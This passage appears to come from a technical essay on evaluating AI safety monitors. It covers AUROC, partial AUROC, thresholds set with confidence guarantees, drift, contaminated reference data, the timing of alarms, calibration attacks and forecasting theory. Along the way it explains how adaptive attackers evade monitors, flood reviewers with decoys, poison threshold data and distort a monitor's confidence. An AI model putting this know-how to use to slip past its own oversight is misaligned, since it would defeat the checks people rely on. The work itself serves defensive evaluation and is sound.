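The two numbers therefore don't belong to the same ROC curve, and Gao leaves the pair out of a chart that compares AUROC with detection. Three other monitors in that test have both figures calculated per case. One of them, which read only the activations at the end of the agent's input, had an AUROC of 0.80 and caught 2 of the 38 cases. If the cases are independent, even a monitor that catches none of the 38 could have a true detection rate of up to about 9%.

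Gao did not test adaptive attackers and lists them as an open problem. These gaps between AUROC and detection appeared without anyone trying to exploit the threshold, and the audit does not measure how much further detection would fall if someone did.

### The case for AUROC

AUROC is useful while a monitor is still in development. A developer can calculate it, and use it to compare two sets of scores, before anyone has chosen a threshold or decided how many false alarms are acceptable. It also doesn't depend on the proportion of attacks in the data. If an attacker sends twice as many of the same attacks, AUROC stays the same, but the share of alarms that are real rises.

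AUROC is also usually less noisy than a detection rate at a very low false-alarm rate, because it uses every pair of items. The detection rate depends on the few benign items with the highest scores. Taub and colleagues had 10,000 benign items, so a false-alarm rate of 0.1% meant ten false alarms. They considered lower rates too unstable to compare, since one more false alarm could greatly change the detection rate.

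Small test sets make detection rates at low false-alarm rates much less reliable. One of the detectors that Akinrele and Gowda tested had an average AUROC of 0.91 but detected no attacks at a false-alarm rate of 1%. This is weak evidence that the AUROC was misleading, because the test set had only 40 benign prompts. A 1% limit therefore allowed no false alarms, and a single benign prompt that scored above every attack would reduce the detection rate to zero. At 5%, which allows two false alarms, the detector caught 45% of attacks on average.

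Škvára and colleagues tested whether the choice of metric matters much in practice by running four standard anomaly detection algorithms on a large collection of benchmark datasets. The four algorithms ranked in much the same order under most metrics, and they concluded that AUROC is not a particularly bad choice for comparing detectors. Extreme curves like the one in the percentile example seemed to be rare. This is reassuring for ordinary anomalies, but nobody had designed the anomalies in these datasets to stay below a threshold.

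### Partial AUROC as a repair

An obvious repair is to average only over the false-alarm rates that an operator might accept. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025) traces this *partial AUROC* to a 1989 paper by McClish. In its usual form it covers the range from zero to some limit *a*, and dividing by *a* puts it on a scale from 0 to 1:

partial AUROC = (1/*a*) ∫₀ᵃ D(*u*) d*u*

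It is also the probability that a random attack scores higher than a benign item drawn at random from the highest-scoring share *a* of benign items. For example, *Exploring Self-Supervised Audio Models for Generalized Anomalous Sound Detection* (2025) compares abnormal machine sounds with only the 10% of normal sounds with the highest anomaly scores.

In the percentile example, the partial AUROC up to a 1% false positive rate is zero, which correctly shows that the monitor fails. But the result depends heavily on the range. For the same monitor and attacks, it is 0.70 up to 5% and 0.85 up to 10%. If a monitor will run at 1%, a developer who reports the partial AUROC up to 10% can still give a high score to a monitor that catches none of the attacks.

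If the range for partial AUROC ends at the operator's own false-alarm rate, it gives a much better guarantee than full AUROC. Partial AUROC is the average detection rate over that range, and loosening the threshold never lowers detection, so the average can't exceed the rate at the upper end. A partial AUROC of 0.6 up to 1% therefore guarantees at least 60% detection at 1%, on the attacks in the test. But a low partial AUROC doesn't imply a low detection rate. If every attack scored just above the threshold, the monitor would catch them all with a partial AUROC close to zero.

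An operator who has already fixed the false-alarm rate could simply report the detection rate there. Taub and colleagues prefer partial AUROC, partly because an average over a range should be steadier than a single point. However, the medical statistics paper *The clinical meaning of the area under a receiver operating characteristic curve* warns that comparisons of partial areas may have too little statistical power, and that the outcome can depend strongly on the chosen range.

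The anomaly detection study by Škvára and colleagues has the most direct evidence. They chose the best algorithm and settings by one metric, then measured how far that choice fell short of the best available one on another metric. They used the same data for both steps, so the shortfall comes from the mismatch between metrics.

| Metric used to choose the detector | Average loss in detection rate at 5% false alarms | Average loss in detection rate at 1% false alarms |
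|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 1.0% | 2.4% |
| Partial AUROC up to 5% | 0.4% | 0.9% |
| Partial AUROC up to 1% | 2.1% | 0.5% |
| Detection rate at 5% false alarms | none | 4.5% |
| Detection rate at 1% false alarms | 2.2% | none |

Partial AUROC up to 5% was better than full AUROC at both settings. A developer who optimised detection at 5% false alarms but then had to run the monitor at 1% lost 4.5% on average, nearly twice the loss from choosing by AUROC. These losses are all small compared with the effect of an adaptive attacker, who can eliminate most of a monitor's detection rate.

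Training a monitor to maximise partial AUROC has had mixed results. Gao tried this with a monitor that predicts whether a language model will refuse a request, using false-positive rates up to 10%. Full AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but detection at the 10% setting rose from 78% to 81%, with fewer false alarms. A separate attempt aimed at the 5% setting cut detection there from 72% to 57%. Gao had seen the test results before trying either version and treats the improvement as exploratory.

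Partial AUROC excludes the thresholds nobody will use, but it still averages over whichever attacks the tester collected. Škvára and colleagues found that metrics calculated from anomalies, including partial AUROC, were no longer informative when the anomalies used to choose a detector differed from those it later had to detect. They exempt only one measure, the volume of possible inputs that a detector accepts as normal at a given false-alarm rate. It needs no examples of anomalies but is very hard to estimate when inputs have more than a few dimensions.

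## Which half of "detection rate at a fixed false-alarm rate" survives?

If a monitor detects 90% of attacks at a 1% false-alarm rate, adaptive attackers can make the detection rate fall sharply, but the false-alarm rate stays at 1% because they usually don't change the benign items.

Detection rates can vary widely while false alarms stay within their limit, even when no attacker adapts. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* tested the same methods for setting thresholds on two collections of harmful language-model output, and false alarms stayed within the chosen limits on both. The detection rate was close to 100% on the collection scored by a classifier trained on similar data, but stayed below 80% on the one scored by a general-purpose safety classifier.

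### Setting the threshold with confidence

If the threshold is set at the 95th percentile of a benign sample, the true false-alarm rate will exceed 5% about half the time, because the sample's 95th percentile is about as likely to lie below the true one as above it. *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)* (Tong, Feng and Li, 2016) showed this with 1,000 simulated datasets, setting a threshold on each. Only about half of the thresholds kept the true rate below 5%. Cross-validation, which averages the error over several splits of the data, did no better.

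Their remedy is to choose the threshold by rank. The operator sets aside *n* benign items that played no part in training the monitor, sorts their scores from lowest to highest, and uses the *k*-th score as the threshold. Let *a* be the highest acceptable false-alarm rate and *δ* the acceptable risk of exceeding it. The ideal threshold is the score that exactly a share *a* of all benign items exceed. The chosen threshold is too low if at least *k* of the *n* scores fall below the ideal one. Each score does so with probability 1 − *a*, and therefore

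P(true false-alarm rate > *a*) = Σ C(*n*, *j*) (1 − *a*)^*j* *a*^(*n* − *j*), summed from *j* = *k* to *n*

The operator takes the smallest *k* that makes this probability at most *δ*. The formula is exact if no two items can have the same score. As Gao notes, ties only make the result more conservative, provided the monitor raises an alarm only for scores strictly above the threshold.

The strictest possible choice is *k* = *n*, which puts the threshold at the highest benign score in the sample. The sum then has a single term, (1 − *a*)^*n*, and this is no larger than *δ* only if

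*n* ≥ log(*δ*) / log(1 − *a*)

With fewer benign items, this method cannot give the guarantee at all.

| Limit on false alarms | Benign items needed for 95% confidence | Benign items needed for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 44 |
| 5% | 59 | 90 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 46,050 |

For 95% confidence, the number is roughly three divided by the limit. The last row matches the highest rate that antivirus experts tolerate, one false alarm in 10,000.

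An operator who has only the minimum sample misses more attacks, because the threshold has to be higher than the limit itself requires. With 299 benign items and a 1% limit, none of them may score above the threshold. With 1,000 items, four may (0.4%), and with 10,000 items, 83 may (0.83%).

The guarantee can survive adaptation because this calculation doesn't involve attacks. It doesn't involve the monitor's quality either, so a monitor that assigned random scores or never raised an alarm would also satisfy the guarantee. Gao encountered the second case in a test on a web-browsing agent, with only 23 independent benign units for setting thresholds. Even a 10% false-alarm limit requires 29, so Gao's procedure set the threshold at infinity. The monitor therefore never raised an alarm, and Gao doesn't count its zero false-alarm rate as a success.

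A weaker guarantee needs less data. One method in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* keeps the false-alarm rate below the limit only on average, over all the benign samples an operator might have drawn. It needs just 19 benign items for a 5% limit, 99 for 1% and 999 for 0.1%. Its thresholds are less strict, so it detected more in the experiments. But an operator has only one sample, and the threshold set from that sample may well give a false-alarm rate above the limit.

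Even the stronger guarantee covers only one threshold at a time. An operator who resets the threshold every week, each time with 95% confidence of staying within the limit, could expect to exceed it in two or three weeks of the year.

### What counts as one item

The 59 items have to be independent, and they have to be the same kind of unit as the one the limit applies to. If a monitor has a false-alarm rate *p* per check and makes *n* independent checks during a harmless task, the rate per task is

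1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

This gives the 40% mentioned earlier for ten checks at 5% each, and 64% for twenty. In practice the checks within a task are rarely independent, so Gao can guarantee only that the rate for ten checks is between 5% and 50%. It would be 5% if the same tasks set off the alarm at every check, and 50% if no task set it off twice.

Ranking whole tasks avoids this uncertainty. The operator applies the rank method to the highest score from each harmless task, so checks within the same task can depend on each other without affecting the method's validity. The sample must then contain 59 tasks, however many checks each one includes.

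The detection rate also depends on what counts as one case. Gao re-analysed a test on AI agents, using a monitor that had access only to what an outside observer could see. With the false-alarm rate set at 5%, the monitor detected 5 of 14 unsafe cases when each case was a single attempt at a task, but 2 of 38 when each case was ten attempts. The scores were the same, but the ten-attempt cases required a much stricter threshold. The exact size of the drop means little, because the numbers are small and Gao made the comparison after the main test.

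A limit on the overall false-alarm rate doesn't protect every group of users. In the ten-attempt version, the same monitor's overall rate was 2.7%, but both of its false alarms came from tasks in the messaging program Slack, where the rate was 14%.

### How the false-alarm guarantee can fail

The guarantee assumes that future benign items resemble the sample. In one of Gao's tests, 100 benign cases gave 95% confidence that a monitor's false-alarm rate was below 8.9%, but the rate on the test cases was 18.7% (14 of 75). If both sets had come from the same distribution, the chance of 14 or more false alarms would have been under 0.2%, so bad luck is unlikely to explain the gap. The benign cases had changed, even though nobody had adapted to the monitor.

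Some benign traffic is also much harder to tell from attacks. Akinrele and Gowda tested LLM Guard, an off-the-shelf prompt-injection detector, on a collection whose benign prompts deliberately contain attack-like wording. It detected none of the attacks at a 1% false-alarm rate and 0.3% of them at 5%. On a more conventional collection, it had the best detection rates of the detectors they compared at both false-alarm rates. The attacks differed too, but the benign prompts probably account for much of the gap. Akinrele and Gowda read each detection rate off that test set's ROC curve, so they effectively chose a new threshold for every collection. An operator who had already fixed the threshold would have seen extra false alarms from the harder benign prompts.

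Attackers can also cause false alarms deliberately. *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword* (Zhang, Xiong and Mao, 2024) studied attackers who want a safeguard to reject other people's harmless requests. An attacker who could add a short text to those requests got Llama Guard 3, a widely used safety classifier, to block more than 97% of them. In another scenario, the attacker tampered with the fine-tuning of a ChatGPT model, which then refused 78% of harmless requests. Both scenarios require access that an ordinary user doesn't have.

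Flooding reviewers needs no such access, because the attacker only has to send decoys that set off the alarm. Network security has long dealt with such floods. *Strategic Alert Throttling for Intrusion Detection Systems* (2008) recounts an FBI warning in March 2001 about a program that automated them. *Adaptive Alert Throttling for Intrusion Detection Systems* (2013) says they leave analysts unable to tell real attacks from false ones. Many security teams already have little spare capacity. *Cutting the Fuse* (2025) repeats an estimate that a typical company's security centre may get over 17,000 alerts a week, more than half of them false.

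In the earlier worked example, the monitor raised 1,890 alarms, 900 of them for real attacks. Suppose reviewers can check 2,000 alarms, and attackers add 8,110 harmless decoys that all set off the alarm. There are now 10,000 alarms, so reviewers who pick at random will check one in five and find about 180 of the 1,000 attacks. The monitor still has a detection rate of 90%. Its false-alarm rate is still 1% if the operator counts only ordinary users' items, or 8.5% if the decoys count as benign. Reviewers now miss 82% of the attacks, which neither the detection rate nor the false-alarm rate measures. An operator therefore also needs to compare the number of alarms with how many reviewers can check. Automating the review may not help, because *From Shield to Target* (2026) argues that attackers can overload an AI reviewer as well.

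### Resetting the threshold on live traffic

Drift gives operators a reason to reset the threshold regularly on recent traffic, but that traffic may contain unnoticed attacks. In *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*, Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025) analysed what happens when outliers like these end up in the supposedly benign sample used to set the threshold. On all nine of their datasets, false alarms fell below the intended rate and the detector usually missed more outliers. Hidden attacks tend to have high scores, which push the threshold up.

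The loss in detection can be large. Suppose an operator treats 10,000 logged items as benign, but 200 of them are attacks that score higher than every truly benign item. A 1% false-alarm limit leaves 100 items above the threshold, all of them attacks. The monitor misses the other 100 attacks and raises no false alarms, although a lower threshold would have separated the two groups perfectly.

Hidden attacks with low scores have the opposite effect and can raise the false-alarm rate. Bashari and colleagues warn that adversarial contamination can break the guarantee, but the rise is small if attacks are a small part of the sample. If a share *c* of a large sample consists of hidden attacks, the false-alarm rate can rise from *a* to at most about *a*/(1 − *c*). With 10% contamination, a 1% rate could rise to about 1.1%, which would be hard to recognize as a sign of tampering.

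Bashari and colleagues found that the obvious fix, removing the most suspicious items before setting the threshold, pushes false alarms above the limit because it also removes benign items and makes the threshold too low. The error can build up if an operator keeps resetting the threshold using only traffic that set off no alarm. With a 1% limit, the first reset raises the false-alarm rate to 1.99%, and ten resets raise it to about 10.5%.

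Their own solution is to have people label a small number of the highest-scoring items, such as 50, and remove only the confirmed attacks. *Asymmetric error control under imperfect supervision* (2021) shows that mislabelled data makes the method of Tong and colleagues too strict, and corrects for this by choosing a lower-ranked score as the threshold.

### The alarm has to come before the harm

A detection rate normally counts an alarm no matter when it comes. If an agent has already sent stolen passwords to an attacker, an alarm can help the investigation but can't prevent the theft.

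Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, measured timing on about 6,200 transcripts of AI agents at work. In each harmful transcript, they marked a window from when the agent first commits to something harmful to when it carries out the overall goal. In one example, the agent commits to sending a phishing email at message 25 and sends off the stolen data at message 68, so a first alarm at message 71 would be too late.

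Some of the harmful tasks had been split into innocent-looking requests. At a false-alarm rate of at most 10%, most monitors flagged 78% to 96% of the transcripts of these tasks, but the first alarm fell inside the window in only 14% to 50%. Nearly all of the difference came from first alarms raised before the window.

Pramod and colleagues count early alarms as failures because they interrupt an agent that has not yet done anything wrong. Many came during preparatory steps. In one of the 21 early alarms they inspected, nothing harmful had happened in the transcript at all. An operator who mainly wants to prevent harm would give credit for many of these alarms, so the share inside the window is too harsh for that purpose. It would be more useful to count every alarm that comes before the harm is complete and report separately how many came early.

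Other timing measures don't account for when the harm occurs. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* reports the average share of an output that the model had produced when the monitor raised a correct alarm. In its tests on mathematical errors, this was about half for the simplest monitors. The average includes only the cases the monitor caught, so a monitor that catches a few obvious cases early will look fast. *PrefixGuard* (2026) presents a system that warns when an agent's run is likely to fail, and measures how early the first alert comes.

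Timing, like the detection rate, depends on the attacker, who influences when the harm happens. Pramod and colleagues point out that good results on their benchmark don't demonstrate robustness to an intentional adversary.

The false-alarm rate also depends on what counts as a false alarm. Their benchmark includes transcripts in which the user makes a harmful request and the agent refuses at the first harmful step. Monitors instructed to judge only the agent's actions still flagged 28% to 48% of these on most models. An operator who counts a refused request as benign would find far more false alarms than the 10% limit suggests, though an operator who wants to know about users with harmful aims might find these alarms useful.

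### The standard that privacy research adopted

Research on membership inference, which tests whether an example was in a model's training data, made evaluation at low false-alarm rates standard a few years ago. Most earlier papers reported accuracy or AUROC, a practice Carlini and colleagues argued against in 2021 with two hypothetical attacks. The first identifies 0.1% of people with certainty and guesses at random about everyone else. The second is right about each person 50.05% of the time. Both have the same average accuracy, but only the first is a real threat to privacy.

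Their real example was the simple test mentioned earlier, which was 60% accurate but useless at low false-alarm rates. It assumes that the examples a model fits best came from the training data. Among the 1% of examples it was most confident were training data, it was right only 48% of the time. Its overall accuracy came from being much better at recognising examples that were not in the training data, which does not reveal whose data was used.

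Carlini and colleagues recommended reporting the detection rate at a very low false-alarm rate, such as 0.1% or 0.001%, and drawing the ROC curve on logarithmic scales so that this range is visible. In *Generalization and Membership Inference Attack a Practical Perspective* (2026), Rahmani, Jafari Siavoshani and Rohban use the detection rate at a 0.1% false-alarm rate as their main measure. They found that training an image classifier on randomly altered copies of its training images reduced that detection rate from 19.6% to 0.18%.

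The argument for low false-alarm rates applies to safety monitors too. Someone has to act on each alarm, and neither a privacy attacker nor a security team can do much with a list that is mostly wrong. But in membership inference, the attacker runs the detector and the training examples don't respond to it, so identifying 0.1% of people with certainty is a success. The defender runs a safety monitor, and one that caught only 0.1% of attacks would be almost useless, even if it were certain about each one.

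Similarly, two monitors might each detect 99.9% of the attacks in a test set, where one always misses a rare kind of attack that makes up 0.1% of the set and the other misses one in a thousand attacks of every kind. They look identical at any false-alarm rate the operator chooses, but attackers who discover the rare kind can get past the first monitor every time. Lowering the false-alarm rate makes the test more realistic for the people who handle the alarms, without making the detection rate more reliable against attackers who adapt.

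### What monitor evaluations reported in 2026

Recent evaluations of monitors often report detection rates at stated false-alarm rates, but they differ in what is counted and how the threshold is chosen.

| Evaluation | What counts as one item | False-alarm rates | How the threshold was chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao | A request, or a case of up to ten attempts | 5% and 10% | On separate benign data, with 95% confidence |
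| Akinrele and Gowda | A prompt | 1%, 5% and 10% | From the ROC curve of each test set |
| Pramod and colleagues | A whole transcript | 10% | On the benign transcripts used for evaluation |
| *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* | A whole output or conversation | 5% to 50% | On separate labelled data, with either kind of guarantee |

Choosing the threshold on the test data makes results look better than an operator could expect. When Pramod and colleagues fixed thresholds in advance for their main model, the share of first alarms inside the window fell by about 12 percentage points on average.

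A detection rate can also depend heavily on the training data, which a single figure doesn't show. Akinrele and Gowda trained three versions of their DeBERTa-based detector on different samples from the same collections. In the test with attack-like benign prompts, the average detection rate was 60% at a 5% false-alarm rate, with a standard deviation of 37 percentage points.

None of the main detection rates in these four evaluations was measured against an adaptive attacker. The false-alarm rates are also far above the 0.1% used in privacy research. In the worked example, which has 99,000 benign items, a 10% false-alarm rate would produce 9,900 false alarms, compared with 99 at 0.1%.

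Small test sets partly explain this. Gao set thresholds with between 23 and 372 benign units, and Akinrele and Gowda's largest test set has 1,993 benign prompts. Showing with 95% confidence that the false-alarm rate is below 0.1% requires at least 2,995 benign examples. A company with live traffic could collect that many harmless tasks quickly, but it would have to make sure none were attacks.

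## Can a monitor stay calibrated against an attacker, and would that help?

A monitor that keeps learning which items were attacks can stay calibrated against any attacker. But it can do this even if it can't tell attacks from benign items, so calibration alone is weak evidence that a monitor works.

Researchers use "calibrated" to describe several different properties. Developers usually fit a monitor's probabilities to past traffic, and those probabilities become inaccurate when attackers change tactics. Some researchers prove limits on how far small changes to an input can distort a model's confidence. Statisticians and game theorists study forecasters that correct themselves as outcomes arrive, and only these forecasters have a calibration guarantee against every opponent.

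### Probabilities fitted to past traffic

Before the attackers in the worked example adapted, a calibrated monitor would have assigned a 48% probability of attack to each alarm and 0.10% to each unflagged item. After they adapted, the correct probabilities were 9% and 0.91%.

Let *π* be the share of items that are attacks, *d* the detection rate and *a* the false-alarm rate. Bayes' rule gives

odds that an alarm is a real attack = *π*/(1 − *π*) × *d*/*a*

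odds that an unflagged item is an attack = *π*/(1 − *π*) × (1 − *d*)/(1 − *a*)

If only the share of attacks changes, an operator who knows the new share can update *π* and the probabilities will be right again. Updating *π* doesn't correct them when *d* changes. The quiet month described earlier and adaptation produce much the same alarms, but an unflagged item has a 0.01% probability of being an attack in the quiet month and 0.91% after adaptation.

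Researchers usually summarise calibration as the *expected calibration error*. They group items with similar stated probabilities, measure the gap between the stated probability and the actual frequency in each group, and average the gaps, weighted by group size. Suppose the monitor still states 48% for alarms and 0.10% for other items after the attackers adapt. The gap is then 38 percentage points for the 1,090 alarms but only 0.8 points for the 98,910 other items, so the calibration error is 1.2%. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes errors above 10% as poor. A monitor that misses 900 of 1,000 attacks could therefore still look very well calibrated, because nearly all the items are benign.

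Liu and colleagues measured the calibration of nine guard models, which are language models that classify prompts or responses as safe or unsafe. They compared each model's confidence in its answers with how often those answers were right. Most of the models were overconfident, and their calibration error varied widely between datasets. WildGuard had the lowest average error on prompts, at 14.4%, but its error on individual datasets ranged from 4.4% to 33.8%. Llama-Guard's error was 10.5% on responses from one language model and 49.4% on responses from another.

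Liu and colleagues also tested the guard models on jailbreaks from an existing benchmark. WildGuard classified these prompts best, with an F1 score of 92.8% (F1 combines the detection rate with the share of flagged prompts that are unsafe). Its calibration error was still 34.9%, although nobody had designed the jailbreaks to distort its confidence.

Developers can reduce such errors by rescaling the probabilities. One common method, temperature scaling, makes a model's probabilities more or less extreme, and Liu and colleagues found it useful for classifying responses. But in a monitor with two classes, temperature scaling still ranks the items in the same order, so the ROC curve doesn't change. The probabilities may become more accurate, but the monitor won't catch more attacks at a given false-alarm rate.

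### Attacks on confidence

An attacker can also distort a model's confidence without changing its answers. In *Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration Under Adversarial Attacks*, Emde, Pinto and colleagues (2024) made very small changes to photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection for testing image classifiers. The classifier gave the same answers, so its accuracy didn't change, but its calibration error rose from 3.7% to 47.2%.

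Another of their attacks, with equally small changes, lowered the same classifier's calibration error to 1.1%, so a low error on attacked images is not evidence that an attack failed. Adversarial training limited the damage. Attacks of that size raised an adversarially trained classifier's error to at most 13.5%, though it was already 9.0% without an attack.

Obadinma, Zhu and Guo (2024) found similar effects in *Calibration Attacks*. On small photographs in 100 categories, one classifier's calibration error rose from 5.2% to 60.6%, and its average confidence fell from 92% to 50%. It still classified 88% of the images correctly. On traffic signs, the same type of classifier's calibration error rose from 1.9% to 41.9%. Attacks that only raised confidence did much less harm, because the classifiers were usually right and high confidence was mostly justified.

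Such attacks can be harder to spot than ordinary ones. On the small photographs, one detector of altered images had an AUROC of 0.90 against an ordinary attack but 0.54, hardly better than guessing, against a version that lowered confidence. Another detector's AUROC fell less, from 0.998 to 0.90.

Later studies extend these results to other kinds of model. *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* (2025) tested the confidence that language models state in words. Attacks increased GPT-4's calibration error in most cases, but could appear to reduce Llama-3's, probably because Llama-3 was already overconfident. *The Confidence Trap* (2026) studies attacks that again leave the predicted labels unchanged, but on models that classify items in a network, such as linked documents.

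In all these studies, the attacker can alter the items used to measure calibration. A monitor's attacker usually controls only the attacks, so the calibration error over all traffic would change much less, as in the 1.2% example.

Keeping the predicted label fixed also matters less for a monitor than for an image classifier. Suppose a monitor raises an alarm when it puts the probability of an attack above 90%, and an attacker lowers that probability from 99% to 55%. The more likely label is still "attack", but the monitor raises no alarm, so this is ordinary evasion and lowers the detection rate. If the probability drops but stays above 90%, the monitor still catches the attack, but reviewers who start with the highest probabilities will get to it later. Emde and colleagues suggest that an attacker could also distort calibration to get a model shut down, since operators may withdraw a model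 when its calibration looks abnormal.

### Certified calibration

Emde and colleagues also derived a limit on how bad a model's probabilities can get. They used the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between a stated probability and the outcome, for which lower is better. Write *z*ᵢ for the model's confidence in its answer to item *i*, and let *c*ᵢ be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. For *N* items,

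Brier score = (1/*N*) Σ (*c*ᵢ − *z*ᵢ)²

The limit requires two proofs for each item, both covering every change to the input up to a chosen size. One establishes that the answer stays the same, and the other that the confidence stays between a lower limit *l*ᵢ and an upper limit *u*ᵢ. The worst that an attacker can then do is push confidence down to *l*ᵢ on every right answer and up to *u*ᵢ on every wrong one:

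certified Brier score = (1/*N*) Σ [*c*ᵢ(1 − *l*ᵢ)² + (1 − *c*ᵢ)*u*ᵢ²]

For example, a correct answer with 90% confidence adds 0.01 to the ordinary sum. If the attacker can lower that confidence to 70%, it adds 0.09 to the certified sum.

Both proofs used models that average their answers over many noisy copies of each input. For changes of size 0.25, on the scale used in the experiments, the certified score was about twice the ordinary score in models with little noise and less than 50% higher in models with more noise. Emde and colleagues left out items whose answers they could not prove stable. Doing the same for a monitor would exclude the attacks an operator worries about most, the ones that a small change could turn from flagged to unflagged.

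The worst possible calibration error is harder to find, because changing a confidence can also move an item into a different group. Emde and colleagues estimated it with a numerical search, which may miss the true maximum. On small photographs, the estimate was 11% for changes of size 0.05 and 56% for changes of size 1. Training against calibration attacks reduced the 56% to 47%. For changes of size 1, they could prove that the answer was right and would stay right for only 35% to 38% of the images.

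*CalCErt* (Fillioux, Christodoulidis and colleagues, 2026) calculates an upper limit on the calibration gap of medical image classifiers under attack, separately for each range of confidence. Each limit is the sum of the measured gap, an allowance for sample size and an allowance for how far an attacker could move the confidence. On data like those used to set them, the limits held for 90% to 99% of the ranges in the main tests. They held less often on images from a different source, where the limits for one type of classifier held for only 23% to 57% of the ranges. The limits are not strictly proven, because the method estimates how quickly confidence can change by using its slope at the original image, and the slope can be steeper nearby.

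Both methods cover small changes to existing images. Someone who writes a new jailbreak is not restricted in this way.

### A forecaster that no opponent can beat

A forecaster who learns the outcome after each forecast can stay calibrated against any opponent. *Asymptotic Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 1998) proves this for a repeated game in which the forecaster states the probability of rain and Nature decides whether it rains. For a monitor, "rain" means that the next item is an attack. Nature may choose each outcome after seeing all the earlier forecasts, as an adaptive attacker would. Whatever sequence Nature chooses, a forecaster who may randomise has a strategy that brings the stated probabilities as close as desired to the actual frequencies.

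*A game-theoretic version of Oakes' example for randomized forecasting* (V'yugin, 2008) describes a simple opponent that can keep any forecaster who doesn't randomise miscalibrated. The opponent works out the next forecast, makes it rain if the forecast is below 50%, and keeps it dry otherwise, so the calibration error is at least 50%. Drawing each forecast at random prevents the opponent from knowing it in advance, but the possible forecasts must also be close together to keep the error small. V'yugin proved that if they are always at least *Δ* apart, an opponent can keep forcing errors of about *Δ*/4, or 2.5 percentage points for a forecaster who uses only multiples of 10%.

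*Calibrated Forecasts* (Hart, 2022) gives a short proof of the theorem. Suppose first that the forecaster knows the opponent's strategy, including any probabilities in it. Before each round, the forecaster can calculate the true probability of rain and announce the nearest of *N* evenly spaced values. Rounding adds an error of at most 1/(2*N*). After *T* rounds, chance adds an expected error of at most ½√(*N*/*T*), which equals 1/(2*N*) when *T* = *N*³. The expected calibration error is then at most 1/*N*.

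In reality the forecaster doesn't know the opponent's strategy. Von Neumann's minimax theorem solves this problem for games with a finite number of moves in which both sides may randomise. If the forecaster has a good enough reply to every strategy the opponent might use, one randomised strategy is good enough against all of them. The forecaster can therefore keep the expected error to 1/*N* against any opponent after *N*³ rounds.

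The guarantee is weak when attacks are rare. Guaranteeing an error of at most 10% takes 1,000 rounds, and guaranteeing at most 1% takes a million. For the 100,000 items in the worked example, the guaranteed limit is about 2.2%. Only 1% of those items are attacks, so a monitor that gave every item a probability of zero would have an error of 1%, which is already below that limit.

Better strategies can improve this only slightly. *Breaking the T^(2/3) Barrier for Sequential Calibration* (2024) proves that a slightly faster rate is possible, but that an opponent can still force an average error of about *T*^(−0.456), even without looking at past forecasts. Ignoring constant factors, that is 0.5% for 100,000 items. A looser measure, smooth calibration, treats nearby forecasts as nearly the same. *A Matching Lower Bound for Online Smooth Calibration* (2026) proves that the best possible rate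 for this measure is 1/√*T*, or about 0.3% for 100,000 items, again ignoring constants.

The guarantee also depends on whether the opponent sees the current forecast before acting. Gupta and Ramdas (2022), in *Faster online calibration without randomization*, describe an opponent who sees everything the forecaster does except the random draws. If the opponent can see the forecast first, randomising no longer helps. *Smooth Calibration, Leaky Forecasts, Finite Recall, and Nash Dynamics* (2022) explains that such an opponent can again force an error of at least 50%. An attacker who can see an action's score before deciding whether to take it has this advantage over a monitor.

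### Passing the test without knowing anything

The forecasting strategy in this theorem uses only past forecasts and outcomes, so a monitor could follow it without reading any items. Foster and Vohra (2011) conclude in their review, *Calibration*, that a calibration test therefore cannot distinguish a forecaster who knows nothing about the weather from one who knows the true probabilities.

A tester could demand more, for instance that the probabilities match the frequencies on even-numbered days, or on days after rain. Foster and Vohra describe a result by Sandroni, Smorodinsky and Vohra showing that, for any list of such checks that a computer could carry out, a single randomised strategy can pass them all in the long run, on every possible sequence.

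Sandroni later proved a more general result about tests that use only the forecasts and outcomes and end after a fixed number of rounds. If a forecaster who knows the true probabilities would pass such a test at least 95% of the time, then a forecaster who knows nothing can also pass it at least 95% of the time, whatever the outcomes. The proof again uses the minimax theorem. Keeping the test secret doesn't help, because the forecaster can prepare for a random mixture of possible tests.

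A forecaster who knows something can also hide it. *Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion* (Jain and Perchet, 2026) gives an example in which each day's weather has an 80% chance of matching the previous day's. An honest forecaster gives an 80% chance of rain after a rainy day and 20% after a dry day. A forecaster with a reason to be vague can mix the two kinds of day, forecast 60% or 40%, and still pass a calibration test. Giving every item in the worked example a 1% probability is an extreme case, because it mixes all the items together.

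Calibration is still useful to someone who acts on the probabilities. Suppose missing an attack is as bad as having to do 200 reviews, so that a review is worthwhile whenever the probability of an attack is above 0.5%. An operator relying on the outdated probability of 0.10% would leave unflagged items alone. With the correct probability of 0.91%, the operator would have good reason to review all of them or find a better monitor.

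Haghtalab, Podimata and Yang (2023) prove a more general benefit in *Calibrated Stackelberg Games*. If a player makes calibrated forecasts of an opponent's strategy and always chooses the best response to those forecasts, then in the long run the opponent can do no better on average than by announcing its best strategy in advance and letting the player respond. The opponent therefore gains nothing from the player's uncertainty, but an attacker with a strong enough strategy could still do a lot of damage.

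### Tests that are harder to fool

*A Nonmanipulable Test* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2009) constructs a test that an ignorant forecaster cannot be sure of passing. The forecaster has to hand over a complete theory in advance, with a probability for every possible history, so the test can also use what the theory would have predicted if events had gone differently. This is a lot to ask of a human expert, but a monitor is a program, so a tester can run it on any history.

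The test accepts the true theory with probability one. Anyone who picks a theory at random is certain to fail on a topologically large set of outcome sequences, but such a set can still be very unlikely to occur. Olszewski and Sandroni acknowledge that for any finite list of ways the outcomes might arise, an ignorant forecaster can make failure as unlikely as desired under all of them.

Comparing two forecasters is easier than judging one alone. Kavaler and Smorodinsky (2019), in *A Cardinal Comparison of Experts*, rank two forecasters by how much probability each gave to what happened. If a fair coin decides whether it rains, a forecaster who always gives a 60% chance of rain will eventually beat one who always gives 10%, though both are wrong. They show that essentially only this method satisfies three reasonable conditions. They also prove that no method can always rank a forecaster who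 knows the true probabilities above every rival.

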